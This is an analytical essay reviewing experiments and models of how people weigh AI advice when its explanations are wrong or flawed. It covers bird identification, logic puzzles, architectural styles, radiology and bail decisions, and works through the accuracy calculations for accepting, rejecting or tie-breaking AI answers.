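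Suppose she reveals a six-inch stick. Taken at face value, this is slight evidence for "more". But if she has shown her longest stick, the other four are between one and six inches. If all lengths in that range are equally likely, the other four average 3.5 inches and all five average about four, which favours "less".

Of the 723 participants who completed the game, 67% expected contestants to show their strongest evidence. When a contestant showed a stick that only weakly supported their side, these participants leaned towards the opposite side, averaging 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral. The other participants' average stayed at 50.1.

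A bad explanation from an AI should similarly be stronger evidence against its answer if the system would have given a good one whenever its answer was correct. InstructGPT came close to this, because it wrote its explanation first and took the answer from it. In the credit-scoring systems that Martens and colleagues describe, by contrast, a separate algorithm explains a score that the model has already produced. If that algorithm is as likely to produce nonsense about a correct score as about an incorrect one, *c* equals *w*, and nonsense is no evidence against the score.

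### Mistaking a sound explanation for a flawed one

Readers sometimes see flaws that are not there, which makes a perceived flaw weaker evidence that the answer is wrong. Suppose the person in the first example still notices every real flaw but also mistakes 10% of sound explanations for flawed ones. She now sees a flaw in the explanations for 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 28% of correct answers and 60% + 0.1 × 40% = 64% of incorrect ones. The flaws she sees are therefore about 2.3 times as common in incorrect answers as in correct ones, down from three times when she made no mistakes.

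| Sound explanations she mistakes for flawed | Chance of a correct answer after a perceived flaw, AI right 90% of the time | Same, AI right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 57% |
| 10% | 80% | 64% |
| 30% | 85% | 71% |

Once she mistakes more than about 26% of sound explanations for flawed ones, she should keep even the less accurate AI's answer. At 30%, for example, that answer is right 71% of the time, compared with 70% for her own. If she also misses half of the real flaws, the bottom row becomes 88% and 76%, close to the two AIs' overall accuracy. She should give explanations less weight the worse she is at judging them.

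This assumes that she misjudges sound explanations equally often whether the answer is correct or not. She may instead see flaws mainly where she already disagrees with the answer. The flaw she sees then mostly reflects her existing opinion, so she should not count it as a second reason to reject the answer.

Some evidence suggests that people are poor judges of explanations. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), people estimated ages from photographs of faces with help from a model that highlighted parts of each image. They rated the good highlights 5.37 out of 7 and random highlights 4.71, even though many of the random ones were obviously not on the face. Ratings that close together give little basis for deciding which answers to reject.

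Checking medical statements is hard even for automated judges. When Jiang and colleagues had two more language models judge the same steps, their agreement was only moderate (0.43 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The main judge also marked 17.3% of the stronger model's steps as wrong, while a clinician who reviewed a sample of them found errors in 2.4%. That sample was part of a set of only 150 steps from three models, so chance may explain some of the difference, but the judge may well have flagged many sound steps.

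### When rejection is justified

The calculation uses the AI's average accuracy, which can be very different from its accuracy on unusual cases. Suppose a model diagnoses lung cancer correctly on 95% of ordinary scans but only 45% of unusual ones, and one scan in ten is unusual. Its overall accuracy is 90%. If flawed explanations are three times as common when the diagnosis is incorrect, a doctor who sees a flaw and relies on the average will estimate a 75% chance that the diagnosis is correct. On an unusual scan, the chance is actually 21%, and she should reject the diagnosis unless her own judgement is even less accurate.

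A wrong reason can help a doctor judge whether to keep trusting a model that has been right in the past. If the model highlights an artifact outside the lung, she can ask whether the artifact normally accompanies cancer or whether this hospital's scanner puts it on every image. If the scanner does, the model's past success is no longer much reason to trust it. This check works only if the highlighting shows what the model actually relied on. A false account of how the model reached its diagnosis doesn't indicate where the model will fail, and the doctor usually cannot tell a true account from a false one.

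Wrong reasons matter more to someone who is deciding whether to use the system at all. A hospital that tests the lung model on its own scans may find nearly all the diagnoses correct because the artifact and the disease have so far occurred together. The hospital could not tell from the test score that accuracy might collapse with a new scanner, but it could learn this from a set of faithful explanations. It could reasonably refuse the model for that reason even if every diagnosis in the test was right. Fok and Weld exclude this use from their argument and think explanations may well help people debug a model or predict whether it will work elsewhere.

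The hospital should first check that the fault lies in the model. If a separate algorithm produced the explanations, it may have misdescribed a model that was relying on the right features. Martens and colleagues warn that poor explanations can cause people to abandon useful systems. They imagine a credit officer who receives a list of 20 features with numbers he does not understand. He thinks income is the only reason to refuse a loan, so he ignores the model, although its predictions would substantially improve his lending. They add that people can also use a bad explanation as an excuse to discard advice they disliked for other reasons.

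Sometimes people need the explanation as well as the answer. Jiang and colleagues point out that a medical rationale describes symptoms, mechanisms and excluded diagnoses, and that a reader may rely on any of these even when the answer is correct. A student who learns a false mechanism from the rationale may misdiagnose the next patient. This risk is a reason to reject the explanation, though not necessarily the answer. For example, a doctor can accept the diagnosis and leave the rationale out of the patient's record.

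A loan officer cannot separate an AI's answer from its explanation where the law requires her to give reasons. Fok and Weld cite the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018 and which they say includes a "right to explanation", particularly for automated decisions that significantly affect someone's legal or financial position. Lawyers disagree about how much detail the regulation requires, and it may not cover a loan officer who consults an AI but makes the decision herself.

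Suppose it does apply, and a bank's system recommends refusing an applicant because of "employment stability", which the model never used. The refusal may be correct in that the applicant would have defaulted, but the bank cannot truthfully give employment stability as its reason, however accurate the model is. It has to find out what the model relied on, or have someone decide the application again on grounds the bank can state.

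## What people do when correct advice comes with a wrong explanation

When the app correctly identifies a Cerulean Warbler but wrongly says it has a grey head, a birder who notices the error can respond in three ways. She can distrust the identification, and then keep her own answer or look for a new one. She can use the wrong description to find another answer, for example by searching the field guide for a warbler with a grey head. Or she can accept the identification and explain the error away, perhaps by assuming that the app recognises birds better than it describes them.

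Suppose an AI names a bird correctly, but its explanation is wrong about the colour of the bird's head. A birder who distrusts the name or follows the bad reason will probably reject the correct answer. One who explains the error away will end up with the right bird, as will one who never notices it, so we can't tell from a correct final answer whether someone forgave the error or missed it.

Few experiments have kept the advice correct while changing the explanation, which is necessary to measure these responses. *Don't be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2024) sorted earlier research by whether the advice and the explanations were correct, and listed only three papers that paired correct advice with incorrect explanations: the bird experiment by Morrison and colleagues, the logic puzzles by Cabitza and colleagues, and a clinical study by Kayser and colleagues. Spitzer, Holstein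 and colleagues then ran their own experiment.

### When every explanation is wrong

Spitzer and colleagues recruited 186 people in the United States through an online platform and asked them to classify photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. They chose this task because most people have little experience with it. Everyone read a description of each style and then classified six buildings unaided. For the main task of classifying twelve more buildings, the researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. Each group had 40 people after the researchers excluded some participants, such as those who did not finish in time. One group had no AI. The other three always saw a correct answer from GPT-4o. One of these saw only the answer, one also saw a correct explanation, and one also saw a wrong explanation.

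GPT-4o also wrote the wrong explanations. It was instructed to write a misleading explanation that used real elements of the picture but did not fit the answer. For example, the explanation might describe an Art Nouveau building as having features typical of Art Deco. Participants could reopen the descriptions of the styles during the main task, so they had a way to catch such errors.

Because the advice was always correct, every mistake in the three AI groups was a rejection of correct advice. Each group made 480 decisions.

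| Help in the main task | Correct answers | Correct advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60.8% | – |
| AI's answer alone | 87.9% | 12.1% (58 decisions) |
| Answer with a right explanation | 92.5% | 7.5% (36 decisions) |
| Answer with a wrong explanation | 86.0% | 14.0% (67 decisions) |

People rejected correct advice nearly twice as often with wrong explanations as with right ones. If wrong explanations did not lower accuracy, a gap at least this large would appear in about 2% of experiments (p = 0.021), which is below the usual 5% threshold for significance. But the group with wrong explanations rejected only nine more answers than the group that saw the answer alone, and this difference was not significant (p = 0.29). The experiment therefore does not show that a wrong explanation is worse than none.

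The study also does not show that wrong explanations are harmless, because groups of 40 are too small to rule out a moderate harm. The reported test result implies a 95% confidence interval from about 9 percentage points less accurate than with the answer alone to about 5 points more accurate.

The comparison with right explanations is also less clear than its p-value suggests. The scores Spitzer and colleagues report for later stages imply that the group with right explanations already scored about 7 points higher than the group with wrong ones on the first six buildings. Random assignment can easily produce a gap like that in small groups. But people who know the styles better have less reason to reject a correct answer, so part of the 6.5-point difference in the main task may come from what the groups already knew.

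Most people took the advice despite the wrong explanations. Participants without AI got 39% of the buildings wrong, while those who saw correct answers with wrong explanations got 14% wrong. The advice therefore cut errors by nearly two-thirds.

Spitzer and colleagues report that the group with wrong explanations overrode correct AI advice more often than any other group. This is a sign of under-reliance on the AI, although they interpret it as over-reliance.

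One limit of this design is that participants in that group saw twelve wrong explanations in a row. They may have learned to ignore the explanations after noticing that the answers kept matching the style descriptions while the explanations did not. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that a real system would produce a mixture of right and wrong explanations, and a wrong one may affect people differently if they have come to expect right ones.

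### When right and wrong explanations are mixed

Morrison and colleagues tested all four combinations of a right or wrong AI answer with a right or wrong explanation. They recruited 136 people through birding and conservation groups and an online platform. Each person identified twelve birds, three for each combination, first alone and then again after seeing the AI's answer and explanation. The explanation was a sentence about the bird's features for 69 participants and three similar photographs for the other 67.

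Because they recorded a first answer, they could calculate the hit rate, or how often people switched to correct advice. They call the effect of a wrong explanation on this rate the "deception of reliance":

deception of reliance = hit rate with right explanations − hit rate with wrong explanations

Deception of reliance is the drop in the share of correct answers people adopt when the explanations are wrong rather than right. A fall from 80% to 54%, for example, would be a drop of 26 percentage points, which was the size of the drop for non-experts who saw photographs.

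| Fall in hit rate when the explanation was wrong | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 26 points (p = 0.01) | 16 points (p = 0.10) |
| Sentences | 3 points (p = 0.68) | About 6 points, in an unknown direction |

The last figure follows from two others in the paper, which determine how much the hit rate changed but not whether it rose or fell.

A likely reason for the difference between photographs and sentences is that bad photographs were easier to spot. When the answer was correct but the photographs were wrong, the three photographs showed more than one species 90% of the time. A beginner can often see that three birds do not match, but to find an error in a sentence, she has to compare each detail with the picture or know the species. The sentences were also short and vague. Morrison and colleagues admit that many would fit several species, so even a correct sentence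 gave people little reason to accept the answer.

The researchers also varied the tone of the explanations, using words such as "definitely" in some and "might be" in others, but detected no effect on whether people adopted the advice.

Wrong photographs also made experts more likely to resist the AI's wrong answers. Experts whose first answer was right kept it 57% of the time when the AI gave a wrong answer with wrong photographs, but only 29% of the time when the photographs were right, meaning that they all showed the species the AI had wrongly named. Wrong photographs thus raised the share of incorrect advice that experts resisted by 28 points, while lowering the share of correct advice they adopted by 16 points. The photographs seem to have made experts warier of the AI whether or not its answer was correct.

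Morrison and colleagues combine the two changes into one number by treating them as the sides of a right-angled triangle:

√(0.16² + 0.28²) ≈ 0.32

They call this the overall deception of reliance. The name is misleading because squaring removes the sign, so an overall value of 0.32 could mean that explanations made people worse at handling both correct and incorrect advice or, as here, worse at one and better at the other.

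In this experiment, a wrong explanation was no evidence about whether the answer was correct, because half of the correct recommendations and half of the incorrect ones had wrong explanations. When the photographs were wrong, they showed mixed species 90% of the time if the answer was correct and 40% of the time if it was incorrect, so mixed species were a slight sign of a correct answer. Participants could hardly have guessed this. Their suspicion of wrong explanations was a poor way to judge the recommendations for these twelve birds, but it may work better with systems whose explanations are wrong mainly when their answers are.

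The 26-point drop rests on at most 75 decisions, because only 25 non-experts saw photographs and each saw three birds with a correct answer and a wrong explanation. The hit rate leaves out any decision in which the participant's first answer was already right. The birds also differed between conditions, because Morrison and colleagues used explanations from a real model and selected examples to suit each condition. If a model retrieves three unrelated species for a picture, the picture may be unusual, and its correct name may look doubtful even without the wrong explanation.

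The AI was also correct on only half of the birds, which gave people a good reason to be suspicious of it. Cabitza and colleagues used a somewhat more accurate AI. In their experiment, 22 master's students in AI solved 19 logic puzzles with a simulated version of ChatGPT. It gave the correct answer to 13 puzzles, with a right explanation for seven and a misleading one for six. Its other six answers were wrong, with misleading explanations. After each puzzle, the students saw the AI's answer and explanation, chose one of four options and rated their confidence from 1 to 4.

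When the AI's answer was correct, students were less accurate if its explanation was misleading (p < 0.001). The effect was large. A randomly chosen student's accuracy on puzzles with correct explanations would be higher than another student's accuracy on puzzles with misleading ones about 79% of the time.

However, the students solved different puzzles in the two conditions. Cabitza and colleagues report that the puzzles with misleading explanations were easier, so they think the experiment underestimates the harm. But with only six puzzles in one condition and seven in the other, one confusing puzzle can change the result considerably.

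The order of the puzzles could also have affected the result. To build trust, Cabitza and colleagues put nine of the 13 correct answers first, so all the AI's mistakes came later. At least two of those nine answers must have had misleading explanations, because only seven correct answers had correct explanations. If most of the other misleading explanations came late in the session, students saw them when they were more tired or had already seen the AI make mistakes.

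### Distrusting the answer or following the bad reason

Cabitza and colleagues present their result as an "XAI halo effect", which requires people to become wary of the advice. But they also say the students did not realise the explanations were misleading, based on confidence ratings that were not significantly lower when the explanation was misleading (p = 0.086). These two accounts conflict, because a student who sees nothing wrong with the explanation has no reason to be wary of the advice and could have answered correctly by copying it.

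A student might instead follow the explanation to a wrong answer. Suppose the list in the puzzle where the AI mistook flower names for colours included "rose", "violet" and "daisy". A student who accepted the hint and looked for the word that is not a colour could discard "daisy". She would not have noticed a flaw, so she would have no reason to feel less confident.

The confidence ratings are not enough to determine which of these happened. Students rated their own final answers rather than the AI's, so a student who spotted the error, rejected the advice and solved the puzzle herself could be as confident as one who noticed nothing. The statistical test also treated the two sets of ratings as if they came from different people, which makes a small but consistent drop harder to detect.

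Cabitza and colleagues also report that misleading explanations made students stick more closely to their initial decisions, which would suggest distrust. But they call this difference significant in one sentence and not significant in the next. They also describe a procedure in which students answered only once, after seeing the advice, so it is unclear where the initial decisions came from.

The buildings experiment could have shown whether people rejected correct answers because they distrusted the AI or because they followed its wrong explanation. There were three possible answers, and the wrong explanation was meant to describe features that did not belong to the correct one. Suppose the building is Art Nouveau and the explanation describes Art Deco. People who distrust the AI would split between Art Deco and Georgian, while nearly all of those who follow the explanation would choose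 Art Deco. Spitzer and colleagues analysed only whether the answers were right, but a researcher could check this by comparing the styles chosen in the 67 rejections in the group with wrong explanations with those chosen in the 58 rejections in the group that saw the answer alone.

Two of the study's questionnaire measures give weak evidence of how wrong explanations affected participants. Those who saw wrong explanations rated the work as more demanding (34% of the maximum) than those who saw the answer alone (29%) or with a right explanation (28%), perhaps because some noticed that the explanations did not fit. But they trusted the AI about as much as the others did, averaging 47%, compared with 49% for people who saw right explanations and 45% for those who saw the answer alone. People who worked without AI averaged 46% for a system they had never used, so differences this small probably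 mean little.

The bird experiment gave more direct evidence, because Morrison and colleagues recorded an answer before and after the advice. Someone who distrusts the AI will often keep their first answer, while someone who follows the bad reason may switch to a species that fits it. The hit rate counts both as failures to adopt correct advice. Comments in the final questionnaire confirm that at least some people noticed the flaw. One participant wanted the AI to sound certain only if the similar photographs "were actually of the correct species".

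| Response | Birds | Puzzles | Buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the flaw and distrusting the answer | Likely if the person keeps her first answer | Looks like any other wrong answer | Looks like any other wrong answer |
| Following the bad reason to another answer | Likely if she changes to a species that fits the explanation | Likely if she chooses an option that fits the explanation | Likely if she chooses the style that the explanation describes |
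| Accepting the answer and explaining the flaw away | Looks the same as not noticing | Looks the same as not noticing | Looks the same as not noticing, though what she later writes about the styles gives a hint |

The table describes what the recorded answers could reveal. The published results are mostly overall rates, which mix distrust with following the bad reason.

No experiment isolates people who notice a flaw and explain it away. Other research shows that people can accept an answer without thinking much about its explanation. Cabitza and colleagues describe a study by Eiband and colleagues in which explanations worded like justifications but containing no relevant information produced about as much trust as real ones. They also cite Ebermann and colleagues, who found that people were in a worse mood and rated an AI system lower when its explanations contradicted its decisions. However,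 people who notice a contradiction and rate the system lower may still follow its advice.

An experimenter could ask people whether the explanation was right, to distinguish those who missed the flaw from those who noticed it and explained it away. The question should come after the final decision, because asking it earlier would prompt people to look for flaws. The experimenter would also need to show the same case with a right explanation to some people and a wrong one to others, as Spitzer and colleagues did, so that the difficulty of the case could not explain any difference between the groups.

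### Expertise

Morrison and colleagues found that when the explanation was wrong, acceptance of correct answers fell more among non-experts than among experts, at least with photographs. Fok and Weld's argument suggests that experts should reject more correct answers in this situation, because they notice more flaws.

A short test on six birds separated the experts, who averaged 84%, from the non-experts, who averaged 39%. Expertise probably makes people more likely to notice that an explanation is wrong, but less dependent on it to judge the answer. When the photographs obviously don't match, an expert can still compare the AI's suggestion with the bird she is trying to identify. A non-expert has little else to go on, so bad photographs may be enough to make her reject the suggestion.

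When the explanation is written in sentences, non-experts may not notice the flaw at all, and their behaviour hardly changes. Morrison and colleagues report that correct written explanations made non-experts in particular more willing to adopt correct advice. This claim is doubtful because the result only just reached the usual threshold in their statistical model (p = 0.05), and the simpler comparison of hit rates shows a difference of only 3 points.

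The evidence that wrong photographs put experts off correct advice is also weak. The 16-point difference in the simple averages had a p-value of 0.10, and the statistical model for photographs found almost no effect on experts. Its estimate of how much right photographs help is 1.02 for non-experts, but the adjustment for experts is −1.04, which cancels the effect. (Both numbers are changes in log-odds, where 0 means no effect.)

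Overall, non-experts adopted correct advice more often than experts, but they depended on it more. Across right and wrong answers, non-experts identified 49% of the birds when the photographs were right and 37% when they were wrong. Experts were better at keeping a right answer when the AI gave a wrong one, whether or not the explanation was correct.

Cabitza and colleagues also found that misleading explanations harmed weaker students more (p = 0.04). They compared the most and least accurate quarters of the class, with only five or six students in each. If the ranking included the puzzles with misleading explanations, the comparison is partly circular, because being misled would itself lower a student's rank.

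Beginners do not always reject correct advice when the explanation is bad. Most people who classified buildings were beginners, and those who saw wrong explanations scored within two points of those who saw the answer alone. They could consult descriptions of the styles and had only three answers to choose from, advantages that a beginner trying to name a warbler from a photograph does not have.

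There is less evidence about professionals. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser et al., 2024) compared written and visual explanations in a clinical setting. The journal version of *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein et al., 2025) summarises that study's result as showing that an explanation's factual correctness affects its usefulness. This is relevant to doctors who receive a correct diagnosis with a false reason, but usefulness is a broader measure than rejection, since a doctor can accept the diagnosis even when the explanation is useless.

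### What people learn from a wrong explanation

A person who accepts a correct answer may also accept the false reason that comes with it, and use that reason later when working without the AI. To test this, Spitzer and colleagues had participants classify six more buildings without help after the main task. They then asked everyone to describe the three styles, and a language model scored the descriptions against a correct account.

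| Help in the main task | Accuracy afterwards, without AI | Extra improvement since the first test, compared with the group without AI | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.3% | – | 57.2% |
| AI's answer alone | 65.4% | 16.7 points | 62.4% |
| Answer with a right explanation | 72.5% | 16.7 points | 60.0% |
| Answer with a wrong explanation | 63.3% | 14.2 points | 54.6% |

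Spitzer and colleagues conclude that wrong explanations impair people's ability to do the task themselves. They call this a "misinformation effect", psychologists' term for how false information about an event can distort someone's memory of it. Their main evidence is that the group with wrong explanations scored 9.2 points lower afterwards than the group with right ones. They call this difference significant, but its p-value was 0.085, and their threshold was 0.1 rather than the more usual 0.05. The group with wrong explanations differed by only 2.1 points from the group that saw the answer alone (p = 0.36).

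Most of the 9.2-point gap also existed before anyone had seen an explanation. When Spitzer and colleagues compared how much each group had improved since the first test, the people with wrong explanations had improved only 2.5 points less than those with right ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.97). Both groups improved more than the people without AI.

In the experiment, people who had seen wrong explanations did 12 points better on the final buildings than people who had worked without AI. This makes sense because they had seen twelve buildings with correct labels. Someone who sees four buildings labelled "Georgian" can learn what Georgian buildings look like even if the explanations are wrong. The result contrasts with the opening example in the journal version, in which a student learns from an AI's wrong explanations and fails an art history exam.

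Spitzer and colleagues also argue that wrong explanations hinder retention, because people who had seen them lost the most accuracy when the AI was no longer available. Their accuracy fell by 22.7 points, compared with 22.5 for those who had seen the answer alone and 20.0 for those who had seen right explanations. Nearly all of this drop would have happened without the wrong explanations, since all three groups lost access to an AI whose answers were always correct.

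What people wrote about the styles gives better evidence of harm. Participants who had seen wrong explanations scored 7.8 points lower than those who had seen only the answer (p = 0.046) and 5.4 points lower than those who had seen right explanations, though the second difference was not significant even at the looser threshold (p = 0.104). Some had apparently learned to recognise the styles while picking up false beliefs about what defines them, which would mean they had accepted the bad reasons instead of explaining them away.

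This evidence also has limits. Participants who saw correct explanations scored no higher than those who saw only the answer, so it is unclear whether people learned much from explanations of any kind. A language model did the grading, and Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that such graders can be biased. The session took about 15 minutes, and all participants had read correct descriptions of the styles. A student who relies on an AI for weeks and never sees a textbook might absorb many more errors.

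The student in the example would probably pass an exam that asked her only to name each building's style. She would be more likely to lose marks if it also asked her to explain how she knew.

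## What rejecting correct advice costs in accuracy

Someone who swaps a correct answer for another one because its explanation is wrong makes an error that the AI would not have made. But the same suspicion sometimes saves her from bad advice, so its net effect depends on how often she and the AI are each right. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, give a formula for an advised person's accuracy. If *h* is her accuracy alone, *a* the AI's accuracy, HR her hit rate and FAR her false alarm rate, then

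accuracy = *ha* + *h*(1 − *a*)(1 − FAR) + (1 − *h*)*a* × HR

The three terms are the ways she can end up with the right answer: she and the AI are both right from the start (*ha*), she is right and keeps her answer when the AI is wrong, or she is wrong and adopts the AI's answer when it is right.

If a person is right 70% of the time, an AI is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, both are right in 63% of cases, only the person in 7%, and only the AI in 27%. Suppose she accepts the AI's answer in 60% of the cases where only it is right (her hit rate) and in 30% of the cases where only she is right (her false alarm rate). Her accuracy is then 0.63 + 0.07 × 0.7 + 0.27 × 0.6 = 84.1%. If wrong explanations lower her hit rate by ten points, she loses 2.7 points of accuracy. If they also lower her false alarm rate by ten points, she regains only 0.7 points, because there are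 far fewer cases where only she is right than where only the AI is.

| Person alone | AI alone | Ten-point fall in hit rate | Ten-point fall in false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 99% | −3.0 points | +0.1 points |
| 70% | 90% | −2.7 points | +0.7 points |
| 80% | 80% | −1.6 points | +1.6 points |
| 90% | 70% | −0.7 points | +2.7 points |

When a person's rates of accepting correct and incorrect AI recommendations fall by the same amount, her accuracy stays the same if she and the AI are equally accurate on their own. Her accuracy rises if she is more accurate than the AI.

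The falls need not be equal, though. In the bird experiment, wrong photographs lowered experts' hit rate by 16 points but made them 28 points better at resisting wrong answers. If those experts, who scored 84% on the short test, reacted the same way to an AI that was right 90% of the time, the formula gives a loss of 2.3 points of accuracy and a gain of 2.4, so the wrong photographs would do no harm overall. With the AI in the experiment, which was right half the time, the gain would be much larger than the loss. Non-experts, who averaged 39% on the test, would lose more. Their 26-point fall in hit rate would lower their accuracy by about 14 points with the 90% AI, less whatever they gained by resisting its errors.

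The formula assumes that there are two possible answers and that the person's errors are independent of the AI's. If they tend to err on the same cases, they disagree less often, and both the loss and the gain shrink. For example, if both are wrong in 6% of cases instead of 3%, only the AI is right in 24% of cases and only the person in 4%. The ten-point falls then lower accuracy by 2.4 points and raise it by 0.4, so the loss is six times the gain instead of about four times.

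Berger and colleagues also assume that nobody abandons an answer that the AI shares. This leaves out a person who correctly identifies a Cerulean Warbler, sees the AI name the same bird, and then changes her mind because of the grey head in its explanation. Such reversals may be rare, since agreement is reassuring, but in the example the person and the AI are both right in 63% of cases. If a wrong explanation put her off in only one in 20 of these, her accuracy would fall by 3.2 points, more than it would from a ten-point fall in the hit rate. Outside experiments, people often see the advice before they have settled on an answer, so they have no initial agreement to keep them from rejecting it.

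### Accepting every answer or redoing the flagged ones

A careful person might accept the AI's answer when its explanation looks sound and solve the problem herself when she sees a flaw. The AI described earlier is right 90% of the time, and its explanations have a visible flaw for 20% of its correct answers and 60% of its incorrect ones. We can use these figures to work out whether her approach is more accurate than accepting every answer.

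If a user accepts all 1,000 of the AI's answers, 900 are correct, or 90%. If she redoes the 240 flagged cases herself, she accepts the other 760 answers, of which 720 are correct. At 70% accuracy, she gets 168 of the 240 right, which makes 888 correct answers in total, or 88.8%.

So solving the 240 flagged problems herself lowers the total accuracy by 1.2 points, because a flagged answer from this AI is still 75% likely to be correct and she is right only 70% of the time. If she were right 80% of the time, redoing the flagged cases would raise the total to 91.2%. Even at 70%, she would raise the total from 80% to 83.6% with an AI that is right 80% of the time and has the same flaw rates.

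These totals treat all errors as equally bad. They also depend on her noticing every visible flaw, never seeing one that isn't there, and being as accurate on the flagged cases as on the rest. The last assumption is the most doubtful. If flaws occur mostly on hard problems and she gets only half of those right, redoing them lowers the total to 84%.

### People who keep their own answer

People seem to reject correct advice much more often than they should. Berger and colleagues analysed ten datasets from earlier experiments, with over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. Dermatologists judged skin lesions, endoscopists judged growths in the colon, and other participants judged reviews, news headlines, possible deepfakes and how likely offenders were to be arrested again. The AI was right 77% of the time overall.

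People and AI disagreed in about a third of all cases (21% where the AI was right and 13% where it was wrong). In these disagreements, people adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own 80% of the time when it was wrong. The 80% figure does not by itself show that people recognised bad advice, because people who rarely change their minds will reject most advice, good or bad.

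Berger and colleagues separate the two explanations with signal detection theory, a method for measuring how well someone tells a signal from noise. They convert each rate to a *z*-score, its position on a bell curve, and calculate

discrimination = *z*(HR) − *z*(FAR)

bias = −½[*z*(HR) + *z*(FAR)]

Discrimination is 0 for someone who adopts correct and incorrect advice equally often, and a positive bias means a tendency to reject advice, whether correct or not. The average rates above, a hit rate of 34% and a false alarm rate of 20%, give a discrimination of about 0.4 and a bias of about 0.6. People were only slightly able to tell good advice from bad, and they were reluctant to take either. If explanations are wrong equally often for correct and incorrect answers, their errors don't help people tell the two apart and can only add to the reluctance.

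The hit rate of 34% may be somewhat too low because of how Berger and colleagues calculated it for four of the ten datasets. In those four, separate groups judged cases with and without advice, so the researchers had to infer the rate by comparing the groups. They entered a rate of zero wherever everyone in the unaided group had already agreed with the AI, even though no one in those cases had any advice to reject. But the pattern appeared in all ten datasets, including the six in which the same people judged cases with and without advice.

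### Letting a second person break the tie

The alternative that Berger and colleagues propose is to keep the AI's answer away from the person. She and the AI answer separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. Nobody has to judge advice, or an explanation, at all. The second person's own accuracy takes the place of both the hit rate and the chance of resisting bad advice:

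accuracy = *ha* + *h*(1 − *a*)*h* + (1 − *h*)*ah*

If two people are each right 70% of the time and an AI is right 90% of the time, this gives an accuracy of 0.63 + 0.049 + 0.189 = 0.868, or 86.8%. An adviser's client with the average rates from the ten datasets would be right only 77.8% of the time.

Berger and colleagues simulated the tie-breaking procedure by pairing people who had judged the same case without help. The procedure was more accurate than giving people AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 points, and by about 4.5 points in the pooled data. In four of the datasets, the difference was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The tie-breakers sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right, about twice as often as people who received its advice. But they rejected its answer in only 47% of the disagreements where it was wrong, because people tend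 to make the same mistakes as one another on those cases.

Always accepting the AI's answer would have resolved 21 disagreements correctly per 100 cases. Advised people got about 17 or 18 of the disagreements right (21 × 0.34 + 13 × 0.80). Tie-breakers got about 21 right on average, roughly the same as always siding with the AI.

The procedure is in effect a majority vote, so two people can overrule an AI that is more accurate than either of them. If each person is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the odds that they are right when they agree against the AI are (7/3)², or about 5.4 to 1, before counting the AI's opinion. Overruling the AI therefore improves accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 84% of the time. The AI here is right 90% of the time, so the 86.8% above is still lower than what the AI achieves alone.

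The benefit of a tie-breaker depends on the accuracy of both people. In the datasets where the same people worked with and without advice, the least accurate third did 8 points better under the tie-breaker procedure than with advice, and the most accurate third did 1.9 points better. Pairing someone from the least accurate third with a tie-breaker from the most accurate third added 17 points. Anyone paired with a weak tie-breaker did slightly worse than with advice. A tie-breaker has to be available in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

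Adding explanations to the advice did not remove its disadvantage relative to the tie-breaker procedure. Four of the datasets included 16 conditions in which people saw explanations, sometimes without the AI's answer. The procedure was more accurate than these people in 11 conditions, about equally accurate in two and less accurate in three. Those three all came from a test of spotting fake hotel reviews, where people alone were right 51% of the time, so the tie-breaker was little better than chance.

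One of the hotel-review conditions came close to a wrong explanation by pairing the AI's answer with a random heatmap over the words of the review. Judging from the reported ranges, people were about 3 points less accurate with the random heatmap than with a genuine one, a difference that could be due to chance. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) reports that, in the original hotel-review study, explanations made people follow the AI more often even when their content was random.

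### Experts who discount or override accurate predictions

The studies of professionals look at rejection of advice in general. They show how much accuracy professionals can lose by rejecting advice, but they can't show how often wrong explanations cause the rejection, because none of them recorded whether an explanation was wrong.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays from past patients, with and without an AI's estimate of the probability of disease. The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants, yet its estimates did not improve their accuracy on average. Participants had seen the AI's performance figures and 50 examples of its output, and only 16% of those surveyed thought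 it was inaccurate.

The radiologists moved towards the AI's estimates, but not far enough. Agarwal and colleagues modelled a radiologist's final log-odds as a weighted sum of the AI's evidence and her own initial log-odds. If she gave both their full value, each weight would be 1. The best-fitting weights were 0.26 for the AI's evidence and 0.88 for her own initial log-odds.

Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 30% chance of disease, and the AI's result is nine times as likely if the disease is present as if it is absent. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the probability should rise to 79%. With the estimated weights, it rises to only 46%, so a radiologist who treats anything above 50% as disease would still conclude that the disease is absent.

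Underweighting the AI's advice would reduce its benefit, but could not by itself make radiologists less accurate than they were without it. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists also made a mistake that could, which was to treat the AI's estimate as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Their assessments improved when the AI gave a very low probability of disease and got worse when it gave an intermediate one, and the two effects roughly cancelled. Some of the lost accuracy therefore came from using the AI's estimate when they should have ignored it, and all of it arose when radiologists saw only a probability, without an explanation they could object to.

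Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the bail judges they studied were less accurate than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most chose their overrides no better than at random. Random overrides are usually wrong in the example where the person is right 70% of the time and the AI 90%. The person is right in only 7 of every 34 disagreements, so someone who overrides the AI in a random selection of them will be wrong in about four out of five overrides. But the other 10% of judges in the study beat the algorithm when they overrode it, so forbidding overrides would keep those judges from using what they know.

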